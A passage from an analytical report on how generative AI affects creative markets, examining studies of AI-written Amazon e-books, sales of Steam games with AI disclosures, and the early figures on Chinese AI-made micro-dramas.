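If only the 8% who said they would not buy such games stayed away, a game with a disclosure would lose 8% of its buyers from this group. If half of those who were "not keen" also stayed away, it would lose about 20%. Either loss would hurt a developer but would not stop a popular game from becoming a hit. Both calculations assume that every buyer reads the disclosure. Steam's sales records are a better guide to what buyers do.

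Where a work has no label, people who want to avoid AI have to recognize it themselves. Participants judging pictures and short video clips were right only slightly more than 60% of the time, even though the researchers had asked them to look for AI. When there is a label, people also have to notice it. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 14% of participants couldn't correctly recall who the story's author was supposed to be, although the author's name, if given, had appeared directly above the text.

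Committed fans could still have an influence out of proportion to their numbers, because they are often the first to buy and review a game. If they avoid a new game because of its AI disclosure, it may never reach the casual players who wouldn't have minded. Losing them matters less for a game that is already popular. Disclosure could therefore do the most harm to unknown developers, who also have the most to gain from cheaper production.

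## Books: sales and readership of AI-written titles on Amazon

Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell shoppers. Its records therefore show how readers respond to AI-made books that are usually unlabeled. Two research teams have analyzed these records, both using a detector from Pangram Labs to find AI text.

### The growth in new releases

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text, according to *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026). This is the newest version of a study that first appeared in January 2026, and the detailed figures are in the study's May revision.

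The researchers counted releases with Amazon's advanced search, which reports how many English-language e-books appeared each month in each of 30 categories. The total for 2020 to 2025 was just over 10 million. They sampled 331,360 books by picking ten random pages of search results for each category and month. In early 2026, they recorded each book's ratings, stars and sales rank. They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through the detector. They counted a book as AI-made if the detector flagged any of the preview, though it classified 95% of the previews as entirely human or entirely AI.

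The detector flagged almost nothing from 2020 to 2022, when few authors had tools that could write long passages. False alarms must therefore be rare, at least for books of that period. The yearly totals are:

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | E-books without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | Close to 0 | About 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
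| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

The last column is the product of the other two. It changes little, so AI-made books account for about nine tenths of the growth in releases between 2022 and 2025. Annual releases rose 2.4-fold over that period. They tripled only if one compares a typical month of 2022 with the busiest months of 2025.

Growth also varied widely by category. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases rose 9.1-fold in travel, 5.3-fold in self-help and 3.1-fold in romance, but only 1.3-fold in literature and fiction.

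The increase in titles did not appear in official registers until 2025. The number of ISBNs, the standard book numbers that publishers register, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, because many people who publish on Amazon never get one. Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that self-published titles in the United States rose from 2.5 million to more than 3.5 million in 2025.

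### How many people read them

The AI-made books in the sample had 6 ratings on average, and the others had 83. Much of that gap is due to age, since the second group includes all the books from 2020 to 2022, which have had years to collect ratings. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after release, based on how quickly books of each age gained ratings between February and April 2026. Among books from the same category and month, the AI-made ones had 61% fewer projected ratings than the others.

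The gap in copies sold is probably smaller than the gap in ratings. In the January version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel compared the number of ratings with sales estimates for older e-books and found that a book with twice as many ratings had sold only about 59% more copies. If that also holds for newer books, 61% fewer ratings means about 47% fewer copies sold.

AI-made books also had worse sales ranks. Among books with a rank, the AI-made ones ranked about 35% lower than others from the same category and month. About 38% of the books from 2023 to 2025 had no rank because they had no recent sales. When the researchers treated those as ranking below all the others, the typical rank number of AI-made books was more than twice as high as that of other books. Readers also rated AI-made books slightly lower, by 0.2 stars out of five.

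Reimers and Waldfogel then ranked the new books in each category and month by number of ratings. The top 200 did no better in categories where releases grew quickly than in those where they grew slowly, but lower-ranked books did. Beyond rank 600, the book at a given rank had about 12% more ratings in a category with 10% more releases. This resembles the researchers' theoretical case in which the number of works rises, their average quality falls, and the middle ranks improve.

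The improvement is commercially small. By the January estimates, the 100th-best new book in a category and month sells 2,291 copies in five years on average, with a median of 686. The 1,000th-best sells 397 on average, with a median of 57, or about one a month. These figures include some borrowing through Amazon's subscription service.

The audience of a typical book in the top 200 stayed flat because the added books didn't include enough popular ones to raise it. But some AI-made books were among those with the most ratings by 2025, up from none in 2023.

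### Who uses the tools

Part of the gap in ratings comes from which authors use AI. To measure this effect, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book released since 2008 in eight small subcategories, such as romantasy, world history and US travel. They ran the detector on 9,120 of the books from 2023 to 2025. They chose authors at random and included all of each author's recent books that had a preview.

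More than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by earlier authors. Among the earlier authors, those whose previous books had drawn fewer ratings used AI more. The researchers then compared AI-made and other books by the same author:

| Year of release | Fewer ratings for AI-made books, all authors | Fewer ratings for AI-made books, same author |
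|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% | 35% |
| 2024 | 84% | 30% |
| 2025 | 78% | 29% |

Just over a third of the gap between AI-made books and books without AI text remains when the same person wrote both, and Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the rest to author selection. That share depends on how the gap is measured. In 2023, books without AI text had nine times as many ratings as AI-made books, but only about one and a half times as many when the author was the same. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used for their estimates, about a fifth of the gap remains.

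The remaining third may not be caused by the tool either. A novelist might write her main series by hand and use a chatbot for a quick side project that would have sold poorly anyway. Reimers and Waldfogel also think the same-author gap shrank because the technology improved, but the fall from 35% to 29% is well within the margin of error. The fall from 89% to 78% is more convincing, though it could reflect better tools or better authors starting to use them.

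These results don't show whether skilled authors or novices gain more, because the researchers didn't estimate the same-author gap separately for successful and unsuccessful authors. The comparison also excludes people who have published only AI-made books. Some of them would never have finished a book without a chatbot, so even a book with very few readers is a gain for them.

Earlier authors released more books from 2024 onward than before. In the newest version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel add that these authors' output of books without AI text was stable, so the increase came from books with AI text. The authors' income may still have changed, but the study has no data on what they earned.

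### What readers gain

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much the new books are worth to readers, measured as consumer surplus. Their estimate has fallen a great deal since January:

| Version | Comparison | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Books of 2023–2025 against books of 2020–2022 | +21% |
| January 2026 | The same, if releases doubled | +24% |
| January 2026 | The same, if releases tripled | +53% |
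| Digest, 1 May 2026 | Books of 2023–2025 against books of 2020–2022 | About +5% |
| Digest, 1 May 2026 | The same, if releases tripled | About +10% |
| May 2026 revision | All books of 2025 against only those without AI text | +7.2% |
| Newest version | With and without AI-made books | "only modestly" higher |

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel described the gain from the simulated doubling and tripling as "a quarter to a half". They had not yet used a detector, so they compared whole periods and attributed every difference to generative tools. To simulate a tripling, they drew books at random from all the releases of 2023 to 2025. About 60% of those releases had no AI text, so the simulation also raised the number of books without AI text to about 1.8 times its 2020–2022 level. That number actually hardly grew, so the simulation overstated the gain.

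The NBER digest used the same comparison but gave much lower figures. Both versions put the loss at 13% if the number of books had stayed the same while average quality fell. The researchers had therefore lowered only their estimate of the value of having more books.

In the May revision, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated what readers would lose if AI-made books were removed from each year's releases. These books raised readers' surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure could range from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers replace one book with another.

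These figures also imply that AI-made books received about 12% of the projected ratings for 2025 releases, up from about 1% for 2023 and 6% for 2024. In the researchers' formula, surplus grows roughly in line with total ratings raised to the power of 0.557, so the 12% share follows from the 7.2% gain in surplus. Their other two assumptions about substitution give the same share. AI-made books accounted for 53% of 2025 releases, so the average one had about an eighth as many ratings as the average book without AI text.

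The calculation assumes that the human-written books would have been the same without generative tools. It also leaves out authors' income and any time readers lose looking through weak books. A gain of a few percent could easily disappear if searching became much harder.

### Sales of self-published novels

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, published in July 2026 by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Xinyue Liu, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, used something closer to real sales data. One of the five largest publishers gave the researchers a daily record of sales, prices and ranks for about 500,000 e-books on Amazon. They took a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They sampled only novels whose sales rank had been better than 1.5 million at some point, which excluded books that hardly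 sold.

This left 14,419 novels. The researchers obtained the full text of each one and ran it through the detector chapter by chapter. They measured sales from any pre-orders up to 90 days after release. Their results for different cutoffs can be combined into four groups:

| Share of the text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Sales per title, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
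| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.85 |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

Novels with more AI text sold fewer copies. This may again reflect which authors use AI, because the researchers did not compare books by the same author. Some of the novels with a little flagged text may also be entirely human. In tests, Pangram wrongly flags 0.04% of human-written passages. At that rate, a human-written novel of 300 passages has about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent.

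AI-made novels, meaning those above the study's 25% threshold, made up 20% of titles and 12.1% of sales, but only 10% of the novels in the top 5% by early sales. These figures imply that about 2.7% of AI-made novels reached the top 5%, compared with 6.2% of novels without AI text. If reaching the top 5% counts as a hit, which is a fairly generous definition, AI-made novels were less than half as likely to become hits.

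The fifteen highest-earning AI-made novels each took in at least $220,000 in their first year, and the top one took in $643,000 from 80,431 sales. Eight titles under one author name took in $1.7 million in total. These figures are before Amazon's commission, so the authors earned less. The researchers kept the names and titles secret, so nobody else can check how much of the text came from a chatbot or how well known the authors already were.

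Among sampled novels released since January 2023, the share of sales going to AI-made novels rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Novels with up to 25% AI text had another 19%. These figures exclude older books and nearly all books from traditional publishers, so they are not shares of all the fiction sold on Amazon.

The study's "Top 25" lists also need careful reading. For each genre and week, Chakrabarty's team listed the 25 highest-ranked novels in their own sample, not on Amazon as a whole. By mid-2026, novels with at least some AI text held about 40% of these places. But the reported growth of the catalogue implies that the sample had only about 380 novels from the first quarter of 2023. Science fiction makes up about 3% of the sample, so its first lists may have included every ranked novel in the genre, only a dozen books. A place on such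 a list meant very little in 2023 and more in 2026, when each novel was competing with hundreds of others.

### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets readers borrow from a large catalogue for about $12 a month. Chakrabarty's team compared genres with many titles in the service to genres with few, leaving out those in the middle. In genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles, the lead of novels without AI text over AI-made ones was smaller by 8.5 percentage points in share of sales and 8.4 points in share of revenue.

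One explanation is that subscribers lose no money by trying an unknown author. However, the comparison includes only eight genres, and romance readers may differ from science fiction readers in many other ways. The sales data also don't separate borrowed copies from purchases. The researchers calculated revenue by multiplying units by price, which may count a borrowed book as a full sale.

### Phrases from older books

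To look for a feature that the best-selling AI-made novels share, Chakrabarty's team also searched the 200 highest-earning AI-made novels and the 200 highest-earning novels without AI text for rare expressions. They counted an expression as rare if it had at least five words, appeared in no more than five volumes in Google Books and was absent from a huge snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

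Such expressions made up an average of 41.6% of the words in the AI-made novels and 37.2% in the others. The gap was wider among the top 50 of each kind, at 45.0% and 37.7%. In 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary awards, the figure was 19.1%.

Among the AI-made novels, tenfold higher revenue was associated with 7.6 percentage points more overlap. Among novels without AI text, the increase was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. But the difference between the two increases narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the link with revenue may not be specific to AI.

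Krass describes the results as showing a high degree of copying, but the researchers say they can't show that any passage came from a particular book. The older volumes may not even be human-written. Popular genre novels may share a stock of vivid comparisons, which would explain why the human bestsellers overlap almost as much. The award-winning books may overlap less because they are mostly in other genres.

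### Why the two studies differ

Both studies find that AI-made books attract smaller audiences, but they disagree about how many there are and how large the gap is:

| | Reimers and Waldfogel, May revision | *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* |
|---|---|---|
| Books covered | E-books in all 30 Amazon categories | Self-published genre fiction |
| Minimum sales | None | Rank better than 1.5 million at least once |
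| Text checked | 1,000-word preview | Full text |
| Counts as AI-made | Any AI text | More than 25% AI text |
| AI-made share of titles | 53% in 2025 | 20% over the whole period |
| Measure of audience | Ratings projected to six years | Sales up to 90 days after release |
| Average audience, relative to books without AI text | About one eighth in 2025 | About half |

The minimum sales rank probably explains much of the difference in audience. AI-made books are more likely to have no sales, so the rule excludes more of them and makes AI-made books as a group look more popular. The two studies also cover different kinds of books. In the broader sample, AI text was most common in travel and computing, while romance and general fiction had some of the lowest shares.

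Counting every novel with any flagged text as AI-made would raise the share from 20% to 37%. The result also depends on checking the full text, because a preview can miss AI text in later chapters. Only about 5% of the previews mixed human and AI text, compared with at least 17% of the full novels.

Both studies used the same detector, so they could share the same errors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* points out that these errors depend on how the author produced the text. If AI drafts reworked by skilled writers escape detection and sell well, both studies underestimate how well AI-assisted authors do.

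### Do AI-made books reduce other authors' earnings?

Rogelberg (2026), in *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, reports that the flood of AI books is reducing human authors' pay. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit over the use of books to train AI, the judge suggested that this effect could decide whether such training is legal, but he noted that there was no evidence of it in that case.

The most striking numbers in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* are poor evidence for dilution. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the cumulative number of novels grew 38.3-fold. The number that sold in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by 54%.

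The reported 38.3-fold growth is in the cumulative number of novels released since January 2023. That total would have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters even if authors had released the same number every quarter. On average, about 2.9 times as many novels came out per quarter as in the first quarter, which is a large increase but much smaller than 38.3-fold.

Revenue per selling novel would have fallen even without dilution, because books usually sell best when they are new. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each sells 100 copies in its first quarter and 10 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 novels sell 10,000 copies. In the thirteenth, 1,300 novels sell 22,000 copies, so sales per novel have fallen from 100 to 17, even though each new novel sells as well as the first ones did.

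The researchers' comparison of launches avoids this problem because it covers the same length of time on sale for every novel. Revenue per novel was higher for 2024 releases than for 2023 releases, but lower for 2025 releases than for either. Novels without AI text earned less on average in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of the eight genres. Weak AI-made books can't have lowered that average, because it excludes them.

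This is evidence that new human-written novels were earning less, but it doesn't show that AI-made books were the cause. Earnings rose in 2024, even though releases and the share of AI text were also growing. Writers who didn't use AI in 2025 may also have differed from those who didn't use it in 2023. And because a few books earn far more than the rest, one or two hits can change the average for a small genre such as science fiction, which makes up only about 450 of the novels, spread over more than three years.

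Chakrabarty's team point to fantasy and horror, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common. Revenue per novel without AI text rose 35% in that genre, so they think a general market decline is an unlikely explanation. But this is a single genre, and it may have become more popular. They acknowledge that genres differ in many ways and that their comparisons are observational.

The researchers also found that novels without AI text held about 88% of Top 25 places where AI-made novels were rarest and about 63% where they were most common. Much of that difference would appear even if nobody's sales had changed, because novels without AI text made up less of the catalogue in the second case.

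By contrast, the broader study, by Reimers and Waldfogel, found that the projected ratings of a typical book without AI text stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025. This is evidence against large-scale dilution across Amazon, but not against dilution in romance or crime, where AI-made novels compete for the same devoted readers. Ratings also don't capture lower prices, and a typical book's ratings can stay constant while the most successful books lose sales.

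It is therefore plausible that AI-made books reduced other authors' earnings in self-published genre fiction, but nobody has measured how much of the fall they caused. A better test would follow the same authors from 2023 to 2025 and compare the launches of their books without AI text in genres where AI spread quickly with those in genres where it spread slowly. Following the same authors would at least rule out changes in who was writing as an explanation.

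### Comparison with earlier book markets

A small share of new e-books gets most of the attention. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the most-rated tenth of new books in each category and month averaged 1,013 ratings, the next tenth 75 and the tenth after that 24. The top tenth received about 90% of all ratings. These figures combine 2020 to 2025, so they don't show whether attention became more concentrated as AI-made books arrived.

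The growth of self-publishing after 2007 is the closest precedent. Within five years, originally self-published books held about a tenth of the places on the *USA Today* bestseller list. In the study of genre fiction, AI-made novels also made up about a tenth of the top group, but that group was the top 5% of a sample of self-published novels, which is much easier to reach than the bestseller list. The flat top 200 also suggests that generative tools have so far added fewer bestsellers, relative to the number of new books, than self-publishing did.

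Many producers seem to rely on volume. In the eight subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel collected in full, each year's tenth most prolific author released about 20 books until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. Krass mentions Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon and tries to add ten a week. ChatGPT wrote all of them, and some have never sold a copy.

Chakrabarty's team found that 287 of the 385 authors who released more AI-made novels after their first one published more per month than before. This overstates the effect of the tools because it excludes authors who released no more AI-made novels, and because some of the 385 had no earlier books in the sample, so any later release counted as an increase. Among all 824 authors the researchers followed, 311 published more per month.

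Releasing more books doesn't reliably bring more readers. One author in the January data had 456 titles with a combined 37 ratings. The highest-earning byline in the study of genre fiction had eight AI-made novels.

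## Games: AI disclosure and sales on Steam

Steam, unlike Amazon, tells shoppers when a developer has reported using generative AI, so anyone can count the games with a disclosure and compare their popularity with that of other games. But these comparisons depend on what developers choose to report, whereas the book researchers could run the text itself through a detector.

### The disclosure rule

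According to the law firm Wiggin's *Valve announces AI policy*, Valve announced on 10 January 2024 that it would accept most games made with AI tools if developers described how they had used the tools. Developers do this in a questionnaire before Valve reviews the game. Valve's *Content Survey* divides AI material into pre-generated content, such as art, code or sound that developers make with AI tools while building the game, and live-generated content, which the tools produce while someone is playing. Developers who use live-generated content must also explain how they prevent illegal output.

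Valve narrowed its AI disclosure rule in January 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers now have to disclose pre-generated AI content only if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". They no longer have to disclose tools used only to speed up development, apparently including coding assistants.

A disclosure shows that a developer used AI but not how much. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a page on a site for finding Steam games, sorts the disclosures of 18,364 released games by use. Of these disclosures, 65.6% mention two-dimensional images, 28.9% marketing material, 17.2% music, 17.0% translation and 13.9% code. Another 2.2% mention content generated during play, and 6.3% name no particular use. A game with one AI-made banner on its store page is grouped with games whose art, music and script were all AI-generated,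 so many games with a disclosure can't usefully be called AI-made.

### The growth in releases

The most complete count is *Three years of AI on Steam*, for which the blogger fragwyz checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. By the middle of 2026, about a third of new games had an AI disclosure from the start. Monthly releases with a disclosure had risen from about 13 to 530, and those without one from about 1,030 to 1,320. Games with a disclosure therefore made up 64% of the growth in monthly releases, though this share ranges from 60% to 90% depending on the months compared.

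Some of these games would have come out anyway, with bought or hand-made artwork. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) lists other possible causes of the growth. Games companies laid off about 44,000 people between 2022 and 2025, and some of those people started their own studios. Early-stage investment in game development also fell by about 85% from its 2021 peak, which may have led developers to make smaller, cheaper games.

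The share of new Steam games that disclose AI use has continued to rise. According to GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, 20.1% of the games released in 2025 have a disclosure, as do 41.0% of those released so far in 2026. In October 2026 the share was 49.9%, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). A few months earlier, fragwyz had projected that it would reach about 50% in 2027 or 2028.

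### Estimating revenue from reviews

To estimate revenue, fragwyz assumes 30 copies sold per review and multiplies the copies by the list price. A $10 game with 100 reviews would have sold 3,000 copies and grossed $30,000. At 60 copies per review, close to the median in the estimates for earlier games, it would have grossed $60,000.

The method also doesn't account for discounts or lower prices in poorer countries, and its estimates include the 30% that Steam takes. A free game gets an estimate of zero, even if players spend a lot inside it. The results are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

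Comparisons between groups are more reliable, because a multiplier that is too low for both groups cancels out, but only if buyers in both groups are equally likely to write reviews. If players who dislike AI art write more reviews per copy sold, games with a disclosure will seem to have sold better than they did.

### How concentrated the revenue is

In fragwyz's data, the top 1% of games earned about 94% of estimated revenue, and the top ten alone earned about 62%. About 28% of games had no reviews, and the median game with at least one review grossed about $300.

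This is even more lopsided than another analyst's estimate of 84.6% for the top 1% of Steam's whole catalogue. The two estimates cover different games and use different methods, so the difference doesn't show that concentration has increased. Large successes haven't become noticeably rarer. Madanamootoo and Alla cite an estimate that about 300 of the 20,017 games released in 2025 (1.5%) grossed more than $1 million, while about half earned practically nothing. A different source estimated the share grossing more than $1 million at 1.16% for 2021.

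Revenue is just as uneven among games that disclose AI use. In a typical quarter, the top two earned between 45% and 79% of the group's revenue. GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year* reports estimates by Ichiro Lambe of Totally Human Media for 10,258 games with a disclosure. Twelve had earned at least $10 million, and only about 2% had earned more than $100,000. The high earners included *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, whose series sold in enormous numbers long before generative tools existed.

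Games with an AI disclosure accounted for about 3–6% of estimated copies sold on Steam in 2024 and 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026. The share varies widely because one or two hits can change it. It rose mainly because more of these games came out; the typical one did no better than before. Among games released in the same month, those with a disclosure were 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, or about 3,000 sales, and that ratio hasn't improved in two years.

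If a third of new games have an AI disclosure and they pass 100 reviews at 55% of the usual rate, they make up about a fifth of the games that pass 100. This gap in success rates is similar to the one between AI-made and other self-published novels. Far fewer games reach 1,000 reviews. Of about 9,400 games with a disclosure, 138 (1.5%) had at least that many.

Better tools should have helped, but the ratio could have stayed flat if weaker developers were also starting to use them. fragwyz adds that many games made with the newest models are still in development.

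### What successful and failed games disclose

fragwyz also compared the disclosure texts of those 138 games with the texts of 400 failures. The failures were a random sample of games that had fewer than 50 reviews after at least nine months on sale.

| Disclosure text | At least 1,000 reviews | Fewer than 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions AI images | 57% | 72% |
| Mentions AI voices | 24% | 8% |
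| Mentions AI translation | 18% | 6% |
| Plays down the role of AI | 59% | 41% |
| Mentions human checking | 21% | 12% |
| Median length | 22 words | 13 words |

Successful developers used AI for a wider range of tasks and described that use more carefully in their disclosures. Both differences could reflect the size of the project. Only games with spoken dialogue need AI voices, and translation is most worthwhile for developers who expect buyers in other countries. A larger studio may also have someone whose job includes writing disclosures. A beginner is therefore unlikely to turn a failure into a success by adding AI voices or writing a longer disclosure.

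### Game Oracle's comparison

The 55% figure compares games released in the same month but doesn't adjust for who made them. Ross Burton of Game Oracle, a games data company, tried to make that adjustment in *AI in Games* (2025). Burton asked how many more or fewer reviews the same game would get if its developer used AI. The analysis covers 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% had an AI disclosure. Burton counted reviews from the first month after release, when most games make most of their sales.

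Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* gives the results before any adjustment. Games with an AI disclosure averaged 4 reviews, and games without one averaged 7. Of the games with a disclosure, 19.8% had no reviews, compared with 15.2% of the others. Among games with at least 100 reviews, ratings averaged 84.6% positive for those with a disclosure and 88.3% for those without.

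After adjusting for publisher, developer experience, type of game and release date, Burton estimated that games with an AI disclosure got 52.6% fewer reviews. The raw gap was 43% (4 reviews versus 7), so the adjustment widened it only moderately. If inexperienced developers without publishers had been the main reason for the gap, the adjustment should have shrunk it.

Other differences between the games could still explain the gap in reviews. In a test quoted in PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, Burton concludes that an unmeasured factor could explain away the result only if it multiplied the odds of AI use by 2.7 and reduced reviews by 22%. That threshold seems too low. If a game either has the factor or doesn't, and having it reduces reviews by 22%, the factor can't produce a gap larger than 22%, even if every game with a disclosure has it and no other game does.

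A stronger factor could produce the whole gap. Suppose a low budget reduces a game's reviews by 80%, and 80% of games with a disclosure have low budgets, compared with 30% of the others. If a well-funded game gets 100 reviews, games with a disclosure will average 36 and the others 76, a difference of 53% even though AI has no effect in this example. Budgets on Steam range from almost nothing to many millions of dollars, so an effect of this size is possible. However, Burton's adjustments for publisher and experience should already have removed part of it.

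The estimated loss also depends on the developer. Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* quotes Game Oracle's estimate that "good" studios lose 40% to 60% of their sales when they use AI. Game Oracle found that AI made no difference to the sales of low-quality games. These results fit an average loss of 53% only if that average is weighted heavily toward the stronger games.

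### What players write in reviews

Reviews might show whether players are reacting to AI or to other faults. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) compares 166,745 English-language reviews of games with an AI disclosure to 341,447 reviews of games that use procedural generation, in which developers write rules that a program follows to build levels or whole worlds. Players recommended the game in 68.4% of the reviews of games with an AI disclosure and 86.3% of the reviews of games with procedural generation.

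The comparison group may be unusually good because players vote to give games the procedural-generation tag. A game needs enough interested players to get the tag, but even a game that nobody buys can have an AI disclosure. Free games also account for much of the difference in recommendation rates. Among games with a disclosure, reviewers recommended paid games 78.9% of the time and free ones 50.1%. Burton excluded free games, so they can't explain the 53% gap in review counts.

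Of the reviews of games with a disclosure, 4.7% mentioned AI, and 49.5% of those reviews recommended the game. Leaving out the reviews that mentioned AI raises the recommendation rate from 68.4% to about 69.3%, so open complaints about AI account for only about one point of the 18-point gap between the two groups. The full effect could be larger, because players may also dislike AI-made art without knowing or saying that AI made it.

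Bazzaz and Cooper then had three people classify 600 reviews that discussed AI. Many players treated AI art as a sign that the developer hadn't cared about the game. Some had enjoyed the game but refused to recommend it because they objected to AI replacing artists. Others liked AI when it was part of the gameplay, as in games where characters can answer anything the player types. A few criticized developers for not using AI to fix bad translations. The researchers deliberately chose mostly negative reviews, so the sample can't show how common each opinion is.

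Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, looked for AI-related words in negative reviews and found them at a rate of 22.3% for games with a disclosure and 17.2% for games without one. The difference is within the margin of error, and the comparison group contained only 19 games. The word list also included "lazy" and "soulless", which players use about all kinds of bad games, so high rates in both groups are not surprising.

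Madanamootoo and Alla reused the lists of games from that study to compare ratings. The median game with a disclosure had 85.9% positive reviews, compared with 97.8% for the median game without one. They warn against reading this gap as an effect of AI, because every game in the second group had at least 80% positive reviews, so they were comparing fairly ordinary games with very well-liked ones. Game Oracle's figures were 84.6% for games with a disclosure and 88.3% for the others, a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of 12, which also suggests that the selection of games widened the gap.

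### Why games with a disclosure do worse

Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, reports that Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, thinks Steam's AI disclosure itself makes success "much, much, much harder". Epic runs a rival online shop, so Sweeney has a commercial interest in criticizing Steam.

Players refusing to buy games that disclose AI use probably explains only part of a 53% gap, since the survey of Steam users suggested a loss of roughly 8% to 20% of buyers. Losing early buyers could also reduce later sales. But Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* points out that many players may never read the notice.

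Poor quality and small budgets could explain the lower sales at least as well. A developer who can't afford an artist may also have no money for testing or advertising, and would have sold few copies with hand-drawn art too. AI-made material can also make a game worse, for example when nobody corrects a picture of a hand with six fingers. In that case, the tool or the way the developer used it is partly responsible for the lost sales.

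Undisclosed AI use makes the gap harder to interpret. Burton assumes that developers tell the truth because lying to Valve would endanger their income. If some hide their AI use, their games are counted as made without AI. The measured effect of AI is then too small if those games sell badly and too large if they sell well. Suspicion can also hurt games made without AI. PC Gamer's *RPG dev pushes back against Steam review AI accusations* describes a review that called a game "AI slop", although its developer said people had done all the work.

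Some developers add an AI disclosure after release, which makes it possible to separate the notice's effect on sales from the game's own. fragwyz used archived store pages to find when each notice first appeared. Among games with a disclosure and significant revenue, 22% had added it after release, many around the time of Valve's January 2026 revision. The developer of *Crime Scene Cleaner* added one 20 months after release. If sales of such games fell after the notice appeared, while sales of similar games of the same age did not, the notice would be the likely cause. None of these analyses makes that comparison.

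### Do experienced developers gain or lose more?

Game Oracle's results suggest that experienced developers lose more sales than beginners when they use AI, both in copies and as a percentage. This may be partly because some beginners' games would have sold almost no copies anyway. Players may also expect a well-funded studio to pay artists but forgive a beginner who can't afford to.

Established studios may use AI mainly on weaker projects, such as a game that is running late or has lost part of its budget. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, most of the gap in ratings disappeared. The Steam analyses don't compare games by the same developer, so much of the apparent loss for good studios could also come from which projects they use AI on.

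AI can also reduce a game's costs. The median game with any reviews grosses about $300, so its developer can lose at most that much in sales and may save more on artwork alone. A studio that expects to gross $500,000 would lose $250,000 if a disclosure halved its sales, and saving $100,000 on artwork wouldn't make up for that. If the disclosure reduced sales by 10%, or $50,000, the same saving would leave the studio better off. How much experienced developers benefit from AI therefore depends heavily on how much of the 53% gap it causes.

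Novices may gain less from cheaper production than the savings suggest. Madanamootoo and Alla describe a platform, co-founded by Madanamootoo, where an AI system writes a production plan for a game in about five minutes for less than a dollar. They estimate that a professional producer would take one or two weeks and cost at least $2,400. Students can now produce a professional-looking plan on their first day, but they can't yet reliably tell a good plan from one that only sounds plausible. This is an informal observation by people with an interest in the platform, and they know of no released game that came from the plans they measured most closely.

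Faster work also doesn't necessarily lead to more finished games or more players. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

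## Video: Chinese micro-dramas and AI clips on social feeds

A micro-drama is a serialized show made mainly for phones, with episodes that usually last one to a few minutes. According to Yicai's *China's Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms* (2026), more than 800 million people in China watch them, and the market passed 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) in 2025. Producers now make most new titles with generative tools. Several organizations count releases and plays, but their figures often conflict.

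### Money, cost and speed

ENDATA (2026), a Chinese entertainment-data company, describes three ways in which animated AI dramas earn money. On short-video apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, viewers watch for free with adverts, or watch an advert to unlock more episodes. Some producers instead charge per episode or by subscription and spend heavily on advertising to find customers. Long-video sites such as iQiyi share their membership income with producers according to how long members watch. The data company DataEye estimates in its *2025年微短剧行业数据报告* (2026) that free viewing brought in about two thirds of the revenue from live-action micro-dramas in 2025.

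*AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* (Xu, 2026) cites an industry column that estimates a 100-minute title costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan to make with AI and 500,000 to 1 million yuan to film with actors. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) also puts the cost of AI dramas at about a tenth of live action, and reports that a team can finish 100 episodes in three days.

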